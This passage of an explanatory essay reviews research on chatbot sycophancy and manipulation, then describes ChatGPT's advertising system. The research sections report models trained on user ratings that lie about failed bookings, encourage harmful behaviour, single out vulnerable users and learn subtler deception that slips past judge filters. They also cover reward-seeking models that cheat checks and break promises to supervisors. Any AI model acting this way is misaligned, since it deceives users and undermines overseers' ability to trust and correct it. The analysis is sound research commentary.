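Small changes in wording also affect how often models agree with users. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models to confirm everyday choices, such as naming a cat Luna. In most model families, newer releases were less likely to agree when the user's sentence ended with "right?" than when the user asked a neutral question. But when the user said they had already settled on Luna and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh warns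 that if developers trained models against "right?" questions, a test that uses such questions could make the problem look solved.

Comparing companies is harder still, because different tests give conflicting results. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of whether models drop correct answers under pressure, but the least sycophantic on a test of whether they protect the user's self-image. Results also go out of date quickly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested the same model through OpenAI's developer interface twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

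Sycophantic advice doesn't always lead to worse decisions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the standard chatbot moved people away from their first inclination on average, and made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. The chatbot favoured the user's side but still brought up facts and objections that people had overlooked. Making the chatbot more flattering removed most of that benefit, but didn't make people more extreme than those who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

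## Experiments that trained models to win approval

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update, so outsiders can't tell how much of ChatGPT's flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an experiment, researchers can reward a model for approval alone and compare it with the version they started from. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this with simulated chatbot users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users in *Moloch's Bargain*.

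### Training Llama on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies from 1 to 10. A copy of the original Llama model played the users in most conversations, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played them in the rest. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as having received a thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

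Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, can learn from ratings of single answers, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons needs two answers to the same question. The method therefore suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that a chatbot company collects for free.

The researchers ran this training in four settings. In one, users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or a violent temper, and wanted the chatbot to approve of it. The model learned to encourage them. It told a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards that her plan to take medicine from work and sell it was clever.

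In the booking setting, users asked for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets. The booking tool always failed, but only the model could see the error. Users gave low ratings to replies that admitted the problem, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, or kept asking for details as though nothing had gone wrong.

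Other users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as gambling online or neglecting their medication. In the simulation, those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. In the political setting, the model was already quite sycophantic, and after training it agreed with even the most extreme views of simulated liberals, conservatives, socialists and members of the alt-right.

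These habits appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had rarely shown most of them. Training only on the best-rated conversations helps explain the speed. If the model encourages gambling in 2 of 160 conversations, and both are among the ten rated highest, encouragement appears in about 1% of its conversations but 20% of the examples it learns to imitate.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad replies, so the experiment can't show how often real people do so. It shows that when users reward manipulation, even simple training can teach a model to manipulate them despite its earlier safety training. This happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, as well as with Llama. Bad habits also sometimes spread to settings outside the training. A model trained only to give advice on risky choices consistently lied about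 bookings.

### Why it pays to target a few users

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with a gambling problem probably don't want it to encourage their gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users in the therapy setting vulnerable, meaning that those users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the others rewarded good advice. The model could read notes on each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

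An invented example shows why this pays. Suppose an honest answer has a 0.60 chance of a thumbs-up from anyone. Flattery has a 0.90 chance with the vulnerable 2% of users, but only 0.20 with the other 98%, who find it irritating. The average approval for each strategy is

flatter everyone: 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.214

be honest with everyone: 0.600

flatter only the vulnerable: 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.606

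A model does best by being honest if it can't tell users apart, and by flattering the vulnerable ones if it can. Flattering them raises the average rating by only 0.006, too little for anyone to notice on a dashboard. By the sample-size rule for A/B tests, reliably detecting the change would take about 107,000 ratings in each group. A company as large as OpenAI could collect that many, but the result would look like a small improvement and a reason to launch.

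The change would be obvious if the company looked only at vulnerable users' ratings, where approval would jump from 0.60 to 0.90. But the company would first have to identify those users, and their ratings would then make them look like unusually satisfied customers.

A small change in the average can also have a large effect on training. If a developer keeps the ten best-rated of every 160 conversations, about three of the 160 will be with vulnerable users. If the model flatters all three and ratings follow the invented numbers closely, those conversations will probably be among the ten, so 2% of users would supply 30% of the good examples.

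Targeting is worthwhile only if the model can identify vulnerable users fairly reliably. In the invented example, if q is the chance that a user is vulnerable, flattery earns 0.90q + 0.20(1 − q), which exceeds 0.60 only when q is above 57%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a clue must be about 65 times as common among them as among other users to raise q above 57%. If half are vulnerable, a clue that is 1.4 times as common is enough.

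The test behind the 2% result gave the model descriptions that almost labelled the vulnerable users, which may limit how far the result extends. Williams and colleagues also tried subtler clues, but in groups where half the users were vulnerable. In one version, the vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target people by colour even faster than it had learned to target the gullible, possibly because calling someone gullible had made the original model more careful with them. In another version, all users began with the same information, and the model had to work out who was vulnerable during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and in 20% of conversations with the rest.

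A real chatbot would rarely be told that a user is gullible, but it might have a record of months of conversations with them. Paid raters are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

### Why safety data and filters partly failed

Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues mixed in examples from two public collections while the model learned from users, but the effect was small even when these made up as much as 75% of the data. A likely reason is that the examples came from other kinds of conversation. A model can learn to refuse a stranger's request for something dangerous and still encourage a lonely gambler, because the two behaviours don't conflict.

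Safety examples did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, which could mislead a developer. These tests were already poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original because the test questions contained none of the clues that triggered its bad behaviour.

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They gave it a simple instruction in one version, a longer list of principles in another and a five-point scale of harm in a third. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

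In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. With the false claims filtered out, these discouraging replies were among the best-rated ones left. The judge missed many of them, even though it had access to the error and its instructions explained that hiding an error was deceptive. Users would also find them harder to detect than false claims. They would discover a false booking at the airport, but if they were talked out of the trip, they might never learn that the tool was broken.

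In the therapy and political settings, the model became harmful even though the judge caught most of the harmful conversations. It learned from borderline conversations that the judge let through, and its behavior then became more extreme than in those conversations.

Reading the model's reasoning didn't help much either. When the researchers told a trained model to think in writing before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and often described a plan to manipulate the user. The researchers had repeatedly pressed the model in their instructions to explain its motives, which may have produced some of these justifications. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always match what determines its answer.

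The experiment did not settle whether longer conversations would increase the harm, as Carroll and others had warned. Williams and colleagues trained models over as many as ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. But the training was unstable at that length, so the method may have been too weak to learn a long strategy.

### Models competing for buyers, voters and readers

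El and Zou studied competition between messages. They gave a model a product description from Amazon, the biography of a candidate for Congress or a news article, and told it to write a sales pitch, a campaign speech or a social media post, respectively, that stayed faithful to the source. The model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people each picked the one they preferred. GPT-4o-mini played all 20, using character sketches that included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

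El and Zou trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the version that most of the audience preferred, discards the other and trains the model to imitate the winner, including the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each member of the audience thought of the two versions. A shopper might like a pitch's friendly tone but find its price claims vague, which a simple vote can't convey. For each product, text feedback minimises

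−log π(winner | source) − λ Σ log π(comment i | source, both versions)

where π is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, the sum runs over the 20 comments, and λ sets how much the comments count. El and Zou set λ to 1. Without the second term, the formula is rejection fine-tuning.

They then tested the models on about a thousand new products, candidates or articles. The table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version, and how often GPT-4o judged a message harmful. Relative changes are in brackets.

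| Measure | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: contests won | – | 50.1% | 50.5% | – | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Elections: contests won | – | 52.4% | 53.0% | – | 54.2% | 54.9% |
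| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12%) | 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Social media: contests won | – | 55.4% | 57.5% | – | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |
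| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26%) | 1.37% (+40%) |

Harm rose in most cases, though usually from a low level. The most striking increase was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which rose 189%, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. Llama's disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% after the same training, even though its posts became more popular.

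The paper's abstract pairs some gains with harms from different models. For example, it reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales increase came from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from Llama after training with text feedback.

For elections, the abstract reports a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The gain comes from Llama after text feedback, but both harms come from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. Llama produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric, so the abstract understates the first harm and overstates the second. The social media figures all come from the same model.

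Some of the sales results are also too small to trust. Llama's 14.0% increase in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in a thousand. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two of those checks it found the same rate before and after training.

Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57% after rejection fine-tuning, but its pitches won almost no more contests than before. If that rise is real, it fits badly with the idea that a seller gives up honesty in return for customers.

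### How well the simulated audiences stand up

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different audience, describing each simulated person only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. The trained models again won more contests. Misrepresentation rose by an average of 18% and populist language by 19%, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%.

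The repeat also gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. An untrained model hasn't learned from either audience, so its rate of disinformation on social media should be about the same both times. Untrained Qwen's rate was 1.66% in one experiment and 2.70% in the other, while untrained Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. Llama's apparent improvement after training is therefore not much bigger than the difference between its two untrained rates. Qwen's rate after text feedback was 4.79% with both audiences, well above both of its untrained rates.

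The definitions of harm matter too. GPT-4o counted a speech or post as disinformation if it contained a number that wasn't in the source. One post raised the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan from at least 78 to 80, an error that hardly amounts to propaganda. Disinformation often contains no numbers, and this test would miss those cases. Populist language, such as a promise to "fight for the people", may be sincere.

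People checked 20 of GPT-4o's judgements on each measure and agreed with 18, except on unsafe encouragement, where they agreed with 16. This level of agreement is reasonable for obvious cases, but a sample of 20 is too small to show whether GPT-4o is accurate enough to measure changes of one or two percentage points.

El and Zou also tested their sales pitches on real people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same as the 55.9% in the simulation. El and Zou calculate that a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 6,000 tries. However, they treat the 925 choices as independent. Choices by the same person or about the same product are probably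 related, which would make such a split more likely to occur by chance than they calculate.

The check suggests that pitches that please simulated shoppers can also please real ones. It doesn't show that people preferred the false pitches, because only about 3% of the trained model's pitches were misleading and participants weren't asked to check them. Participants also spent no money. The model made up a claim that a watch case was silicone, for example, and a real customer who bought it could feel that it wasn't and return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real people may punish made-up claims in ways their simulated audience could not.

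Even so, the experiment measured whether the messages became less accurate as they became more popular, which Meta's test of AdLlama did not. Each training run took one or two hours on a single graphics processor, so even a small advertising agency could afford to try the same thing. OpenAI refused to let El and Zou train GPT-4o-mini on election speeches through its customisation service, but accepted the sales and social media training jobs.

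### Larger models that side with their graders

Both experiments used models that were small even when they were new. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger model, OpenAI's o3, at several points during its training. They worked at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They asked whether RL teaches a model to do what its grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. They call this reward-seeking. A grader is whatever scores the model's work, such as a program that checks whether its code runs.

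Reward-seeking is hard to observe, because a model that acts to please its grader behaves the same as one that acts to help its user whenever the grader and user prefer the same thing. To separate the two, the researchers wrote thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts in which graders and users have different preferences. In one example, graders prefer double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

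The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the user prefers them

A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap near zero, and one that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points. Telling the model what its grader prefers would be less reliable, because a capable model may suspect that it is being tested.

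Versions of o3 from later in training sided with the grader more often than earlier ones did. In documents where users were in conflict with OpenAI's leaders instead, the difference between how often the model sided with each changed much less. The model was therefore not just becoming more obedient to everyone.

The researchers also tested honesty with a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the job without it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks, but only 9% of the time if they said that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had also broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about honesty made it far more honest, while those about finished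 tasks had little effect.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports a similar pattern in a task that tempted the model to falsify safety or compliance records. It also describes tests on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat at programming tasks. The one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 points in favour of the grader, compared with 33 for the normal version. The other cheated less consistently and changed much less.

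These results come mostly from programming tasks and concern versions of o3 without safety training, not the one OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may think about its graders when it writes code but not when it chats. The results are therefore indirect evidence about manipulation. If a company trains a chatbot on thumbs ratings, the user is the grader, and a reward-seeking chatbot would aim for the user's approval even when that conflicted with the user's interests. The study did not include a model trained that way.

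A model that learns bad habits from graders may also show them only in graded work. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated readily on tests but still refused to help an ordinary user plan a terrorist attack. It agreed to help when the researchers told it that its answer would be graded and made the grader visible to it. This is only partly reassuring for chatbots, because a model trained on user ratings may treat every conversation as graded work.

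### Which habits spread during training

El and Zou's audience never asked for invented facts, so it is not obvious why Qwen learned to supply them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, where it describes how a trait becomes more or less common in a population. For a language model, a simple version is

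change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z)

where z is 1 if a reply has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the factor by which training multiplies the probability of that reply. Suppose 1% of a model's sales pitches contain an invented detail, and training makes those pitches three times as likely. The covariance is 0.03 − 0.01, or 0.02, so the share rises by two percentage points to 3%.

Training can reinforce a trait that doesn't itself cause the reward. If shoppers like specific pitches, and specific pitches are more likely to contain invented details, then training will make invented details more common too. This could explain how a model came to describe a watch case as silicone. It might also explain why Llama's disinformation fell, if its popular posts happened to contain fewer made-up numbers. El and Zou didn't test either explanation.

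A trait that never appears can't spread this way, because there is nothing to multiply. The paper confirmed this in a toy model where every quantity can be calculated exactly, then tested the equation on small language models. Flattery and exaggeration are common in human writing, so a model will nearly always show a little of both before anyone rewards them.

Developers may be able to predict some of these changes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes forecasts based on how common a behaviour was before RL and how much better it scored than the alternatives. Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains in each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The same approach predicted whether one kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common under different rewards. A company could use it to check whether adding thumbs ratings would make flattery more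 common, if the company had a good way to recognise it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, sets out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers hope that identifying these pressures will let developers correct the cause of a bad trait. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model and hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what each grader rewards helps a model with all of them, while a trick that fools one grader is useless with another. This would be an awkward side effect, since variety is normally a good way to stop a model from learning narrow tricks.

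Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human preferences, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He adds that penalising cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. The booking assistant that stopped lying and began discouraging customers is a small example of this, though it didn't need a general desire for high scores to learn this behaviour.

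Newer models differ in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, gave AI agents 25 chances to pass a check without doing the task, and GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, and models from several other companies cheated more than 10% of the time. Differences this large suggest that developers can reduce cheating considerably, at least on the kinds of task they test.

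Training can also spread good habits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used RL to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic conversations about health, science and education. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that mixing a small amount of this into a model's normal training improved its results on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of sycophancy and deception. This result is much more promising than the one Williams and colleagues got with safety examples, but OpenAI rewarded good behaviour directly, and its model was not also learning from users who rewarded the opposite. The safety examples in the earlier experiment also improved test scores while the model went on encouraging vulnerable users, so a convincing test of OpenAI's method would have to include such users.

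## Advertising inside ChatGPT and its rivals

In February 2026, less than a year after the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI began showing ads to some American users of ChatGPT. Advertisers want users to click and spend, while users mostly want good answers. OpenAI promises that advertisers have no influence on the answers. The design of its system makes the most obvious kind of interference difficult, but some less obvious kinds remain possible.

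### Why OpenAI turned to advertising

In October 2024 Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and said that Google's search results depended on "doing badly for the user", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. By November 2025 he was no longer "totally against" ads and was open to ones that didn't affect ChatGPT's recommendations, though he still thought it would be "catastrophic" to let companies pay for a better place in them.

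Money probably explains much of the change. In March 2026 ChatGPT had about 910 million weekly users, roughly 95% of whom paid nothing, and Digiday's *OpenAI is building the ad tech stack it's currently borrowing* reported that OpenAI would probably use up $15 billion of cash during the year. By October ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter.

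OpenAI gives a more generous reason for running ads. According to AdExchanger, Benji Shomair, its vice-president of monetisation, argues that the company can bring AI to all of humanity only if far more people use ChatGPT than will ever pay for it. Both reasons can be true, since someone who can't afford a subscription is better off with ads than with no chatbot, and OpenAI still has to pay for the computing.

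So far, ads have paid for very little of it. On 31 August 2026, ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year, or about $1 per weekly user. That is about $250 million a quarter, equal to 2% of the third-quarter loss.

OpenAI's internal targets for advertising revenue were $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Digiday's *OpenAI is already building the org chart of a mature ad business*. The research firm eMarketer expected OpenAI to miss the 2026 target by about 90%, though its forecast counted only American revenue. The 2030 target is nearly as much as WPP Media expects all AI search and chatbot advertising to earn that year. Being so far from its target gives OpenAI a strong reason to change its ads, its prices or ChatGPT itself.

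### From views to clicks

The first ads went to adults in the United States on the free version and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. Early advertisers had to commit at least $200,000, and OpenAI charged around $60 for every thousand views. But by late March, one of OpenAI's partners was offering a thousand views for as little as $15, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*.

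In May OpenAI opened a self-service site where businesses could buy ads directly, and let them pay for clicks instead of views (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By the end of August, most campaigns were either charged by the click or aimed at a result such as a purchase, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October the broadcaster CNA reported that OpenAI was extending the ads to 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

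Charging by the click changes OpenAI's incentives. When it sold views, it earned the same from an ad that people ignored as from one they acted on. Now it earns nothing from many of the ads that people ignore. OpenAI recommends that new advertisers offer $3 to $5 a click. At $4, an ad earns as much as the $15 price for a thousand views if about one viewer in 270 clicks. If twice as many people click, OpenAI earns twice as much from the same space.

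### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

Two OpenAI engineering leads, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, described ChatGPT's advertising system in an October 2026 post, which Search Engine Journal covers in detail. While ChatGPT writes its answer, a second LLM called the orchestrator reads the conversation and looks for something worth advertising.

The orchestrator first writes its own search queries. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, if someone asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products, the orchestrator might search for shoes suited to a hiking trip, even though the user never connected the two subjects. The system turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the ads' embeddings. An ad can therefore match a conversation without sharing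 any of its words.

Other checks remove ads that break OpenAI's rules, target a different place or have run out of budget. The system also predicts how likely the user is to view each ad, click on it or buy something afterwards. The orchestrator then enters the best candidates in an auction, which picks the winner and sets the price. As on search engines, a more relevant ad can beat one with a higher bid.

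An ad that wins the auction may still not appear. A final check can block it if it seems out of place in the conversation, and ChatGPT won't wait for a late ad. OpenAI counts showing no ad as a normal, successful result.

If an ad appears, it sits below the answer and is labelled as sponsored. It contains the advertiser's headline, description and picture. A short introduction above or beside these, written by another OpenAI model, explains how the ad relates to the conversation.

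Advertisers can choose whether to aim for views, clicks or conversions, according to OpenAI's advertiser guide, *Ads in ChatGPT*. To count conversions, they add code to their websites that notifies OpenAI when someone buys something or signs up. Their figures for views and clicks update about every fifteen minutes. Barnes thought this kind of fast feedback would make persuasion easy to optimise, although here the system uses it mainly to choose between ads.

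Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's work on ads, says the orchestrator first checks whether an ad would be valuable to the user and only then considers what the advertiser would pay. In AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, he says, for example, that the system shouldn't show a rental car ad to a traveller who plans to drive his own car, however much the rental company bids.

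That is a sensible rule, but OpenAI also needs a way to measure value to the user. In May it wrote that a click can be a meaningful sign that an ad was relevant and helped someone move forward. Advertisers also pay for clicks. If OpenAI relies heavily on clicks for both purposes, its data won't show when the user's interests differ from the advertiser's, as when someone buys the shoes and regrets it. OpenAI hasn't said how much weight it gives each signal.

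### What the system knows about the user

Ads always depend on the current conversation. If personalisation is on, the system can also use past chats, ChatGPT's memory of the user and the ads they have clicked on or hidden, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Awan described a possible case in which a user mentions wanting hiking shoes, the shoes go on sale a few days later, and an ad for them appears while the user is asking for help with a work email.

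Memory is useful to OpenAI because few ChatGPT conversations are about shopping. Only 2.1% involve products that people could buy, according to OpenAI research cited in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s influence on ecommerce sales is minimal*. If OpenAI remembers what people want, or guesses it from a question about formatting a résumé, it can place ads in many more conversations.

Advertisers can also upload customers' email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI compares with its accounts. The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей* reports that 404 Media tried the system by placing two ads about OpenAI hiring people to read users' chats. Advertisers can target a list only if more than 25,000 people on it match, so they can't use one to single out a particular person. But a diet company could still target 30,000 people who had cancelled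 their plans.

OpenAI tells advertisers how many people saw or clicked on an ad, but not what those people said to ChatGPT. Users can turn personalisation off, though this doesn't remove ads based on the current conversation. OpenAI isn't initially offering personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

OpenAI says it won't show ads to anyone it believes is under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. Models have to apply these rules because ChatGPT receives millions of requests a minute. According to Datta, the models can distinguish someone discussing their own mental health, where ads are forbidden, from someone learning about mental illness in general, where an ad may be acceptable.

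Even a very good filter would make many mistakes at that scale. Suppose one request in a hundred is sensitive and the filter misses one in a thousand of those. At a million requests a minute, it would miss about 14,000 a day. The rules also focus on the subject of a request more than the user's state of mind. A man whose wife has just left him may ask only for a gym plan and some new clothes. Neither request is about mental health, but he may be unusually easy to sell to.

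### Whether ads can influence the answers

OpenAI promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, which it optimises for what is most helpful to the user. The separation between ChatGPT and the ad orchestrator, which use different models and code, supports this. Both can read the conversation, but the choice of ad doesn't go back to the model writing the answer, so a hotel chain can't buy a mention in the answer by winning the ad auction.

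This is still OpenAI's description of its own system. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* objects that users can't check whether someone has subtly adjusted ChatGPT to favour a product, because they have no access to its training. Outsiders could still look for signs of this by asking ChatGPT thousands of shopping questions before and after a company starts advertising, and counting how often it recommends that company. A small change would be hard to detect, and a large one would be suspicious, though it could also come from a new product or a burst of good reviews.

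Advertising could also affect the answers through OpenAI's A/B tests, without any connection between the two systems. Suppose one version of ChatGPT fully answers a question about tents in four messages, while another keeps offering to narrow down the choice and takes five. The second version gives the ads system 25% more chances to show an ad. If managers choose it because it earns more per user, advertising has changed how ChatGPT answers.

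No public evidence shows that OpenAI has chosen a version of ChatGPT this way. OpenAI says in its principles that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and Awan denies that it uses ads to keep people on the platform longer. But the promise about time is fairly narrow. OpenAI could, for instance, pursue its 2025 goal of more daily users without measuring how long they spend in ChatGPT.

Rough arithmetic shows why the pressure could grow. At $15 per thousand views, earning $1 billion a year would take about 67 billion ad views, or roughly one a week for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users. At the same price and number of users, earning $100 billion would take about fifteen a day per user. OpenAI could also reach $100 billion by attracting more users or charging more for better ads, neither of which requires longer conversations. But more conversation would help under almost any pricing,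 provided the ads covered the cost of the extra computing.

The introduction to each ad is a more immediate concern, because AI writes it in response to what the user has just said and it appears next to the ad. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the introduction as neutral, and a neutral sentence could be helpful. For example, a user who has said that they run a small agency and don't want to pay for guest accounts would benefit from learning that a program offers free guest access.

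AdLlama had much less information to use, because it wasn't told who would read its ads. If OpenAI used clicks to reward the model that writes introductions, the model could learn which worries to mention and which to leave out, much as Williams and colleagues' model learned to single out vulnerable users. OpenAI hasn't said that it trains the model on clicks, and a rule against doing so would be easy to state.

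### Agents that work for the advertiser

In September 2026 OpenAI began testing ads that users can click to chat with an AI agent sponsored by the business, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. The business decides what information the agent draws on, such as a list of products or a help centre. Colleen Coulter, who leads OpenAI's work with advertisers, called sponsored agents the future of advertising in AI products, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*. In November OpenAI let eligible businesses outside the United States create sponsored agents too, Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions* reports.

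These agents don't break the promise that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers, because the user is now talking to the seller instead of ChatGPT. Shops have long employed salespeople, and most customers know what to expect from them. A mattress company's agent can answer questions about firmness and delivery better than a general chatbot.

Restricting the agent to the company's own information should prevent some invented claims, but it won't make the agent balanced. If the help centre doesn't mention that a rival's mattress costs half as much, the agent can make only accurate statements and still leave the customer poorly informed about the market.

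People may also forget that they are talking to a sponsored agent, because they reach it from inside ChatGPT, perhaps after months of relying on ChatGPT for advice, and it talks in much the same way. They can see from a label who is paying, but not what the agent has left out. Sponsored agents would also produce better training data than static ads, since a business could compare the replies that came before a purchase with those that came before the customer left.

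OpenAI's personal assistant, Dots, could raise a harder version of the problem because it suggests things without being asked and can buy them for the user. If a business could pay to be among its suggestions, the user might never see the alternatives. OpenAI has not ruled out ads in Dots, but it says it is concentrating on the unpaid version first and doesn't use information from the assistant to target ads, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant*.

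### Schneier, Sanders and Hitzig against OpenAI

Shomair says that OpenAI's priorities are user trust, then value to users, then value to advertisers, and that the company has refused some requests from its advertising partners. Samantha Jacobson, another OpenAI executive, said the company would protect trust even if it lost revenue. The company has backed these statements by accepting some real costs. It shows no ads near several lucrative subjects, doesn't show advertisers the searches that led to their ads, and lets free users turn ads off if they accept fewer daily messages.

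Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders don't expect such restraint to last. They argue in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* that AI companies are following social media and will profit from manipulating users on behalf of advertisers and investors. Their main reason is that a chatbot, unlike an ordinary ad, can respond to a person's particular doubts. They imagine asking about a holiday and not knowing whether the chatbot recommended an airline because it was the best choice or because the airline paid.

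Schneier and Sanders's holiday example describes exactly what OpenAI says it forbids, so it is more a warning about later products than a criticism of the current one. They also cite a review of 121 randomised trials that found AI about as persuasive as people, but this evidence is weaker than it may sound. It makes a chatbot comparable to a salesperson, but it is little evidence of whether a labelled ad under an answer is similarly persuasive. Sponsored agents, which OpenAI announced months later, are closer to what Schneier and Sanders feared.

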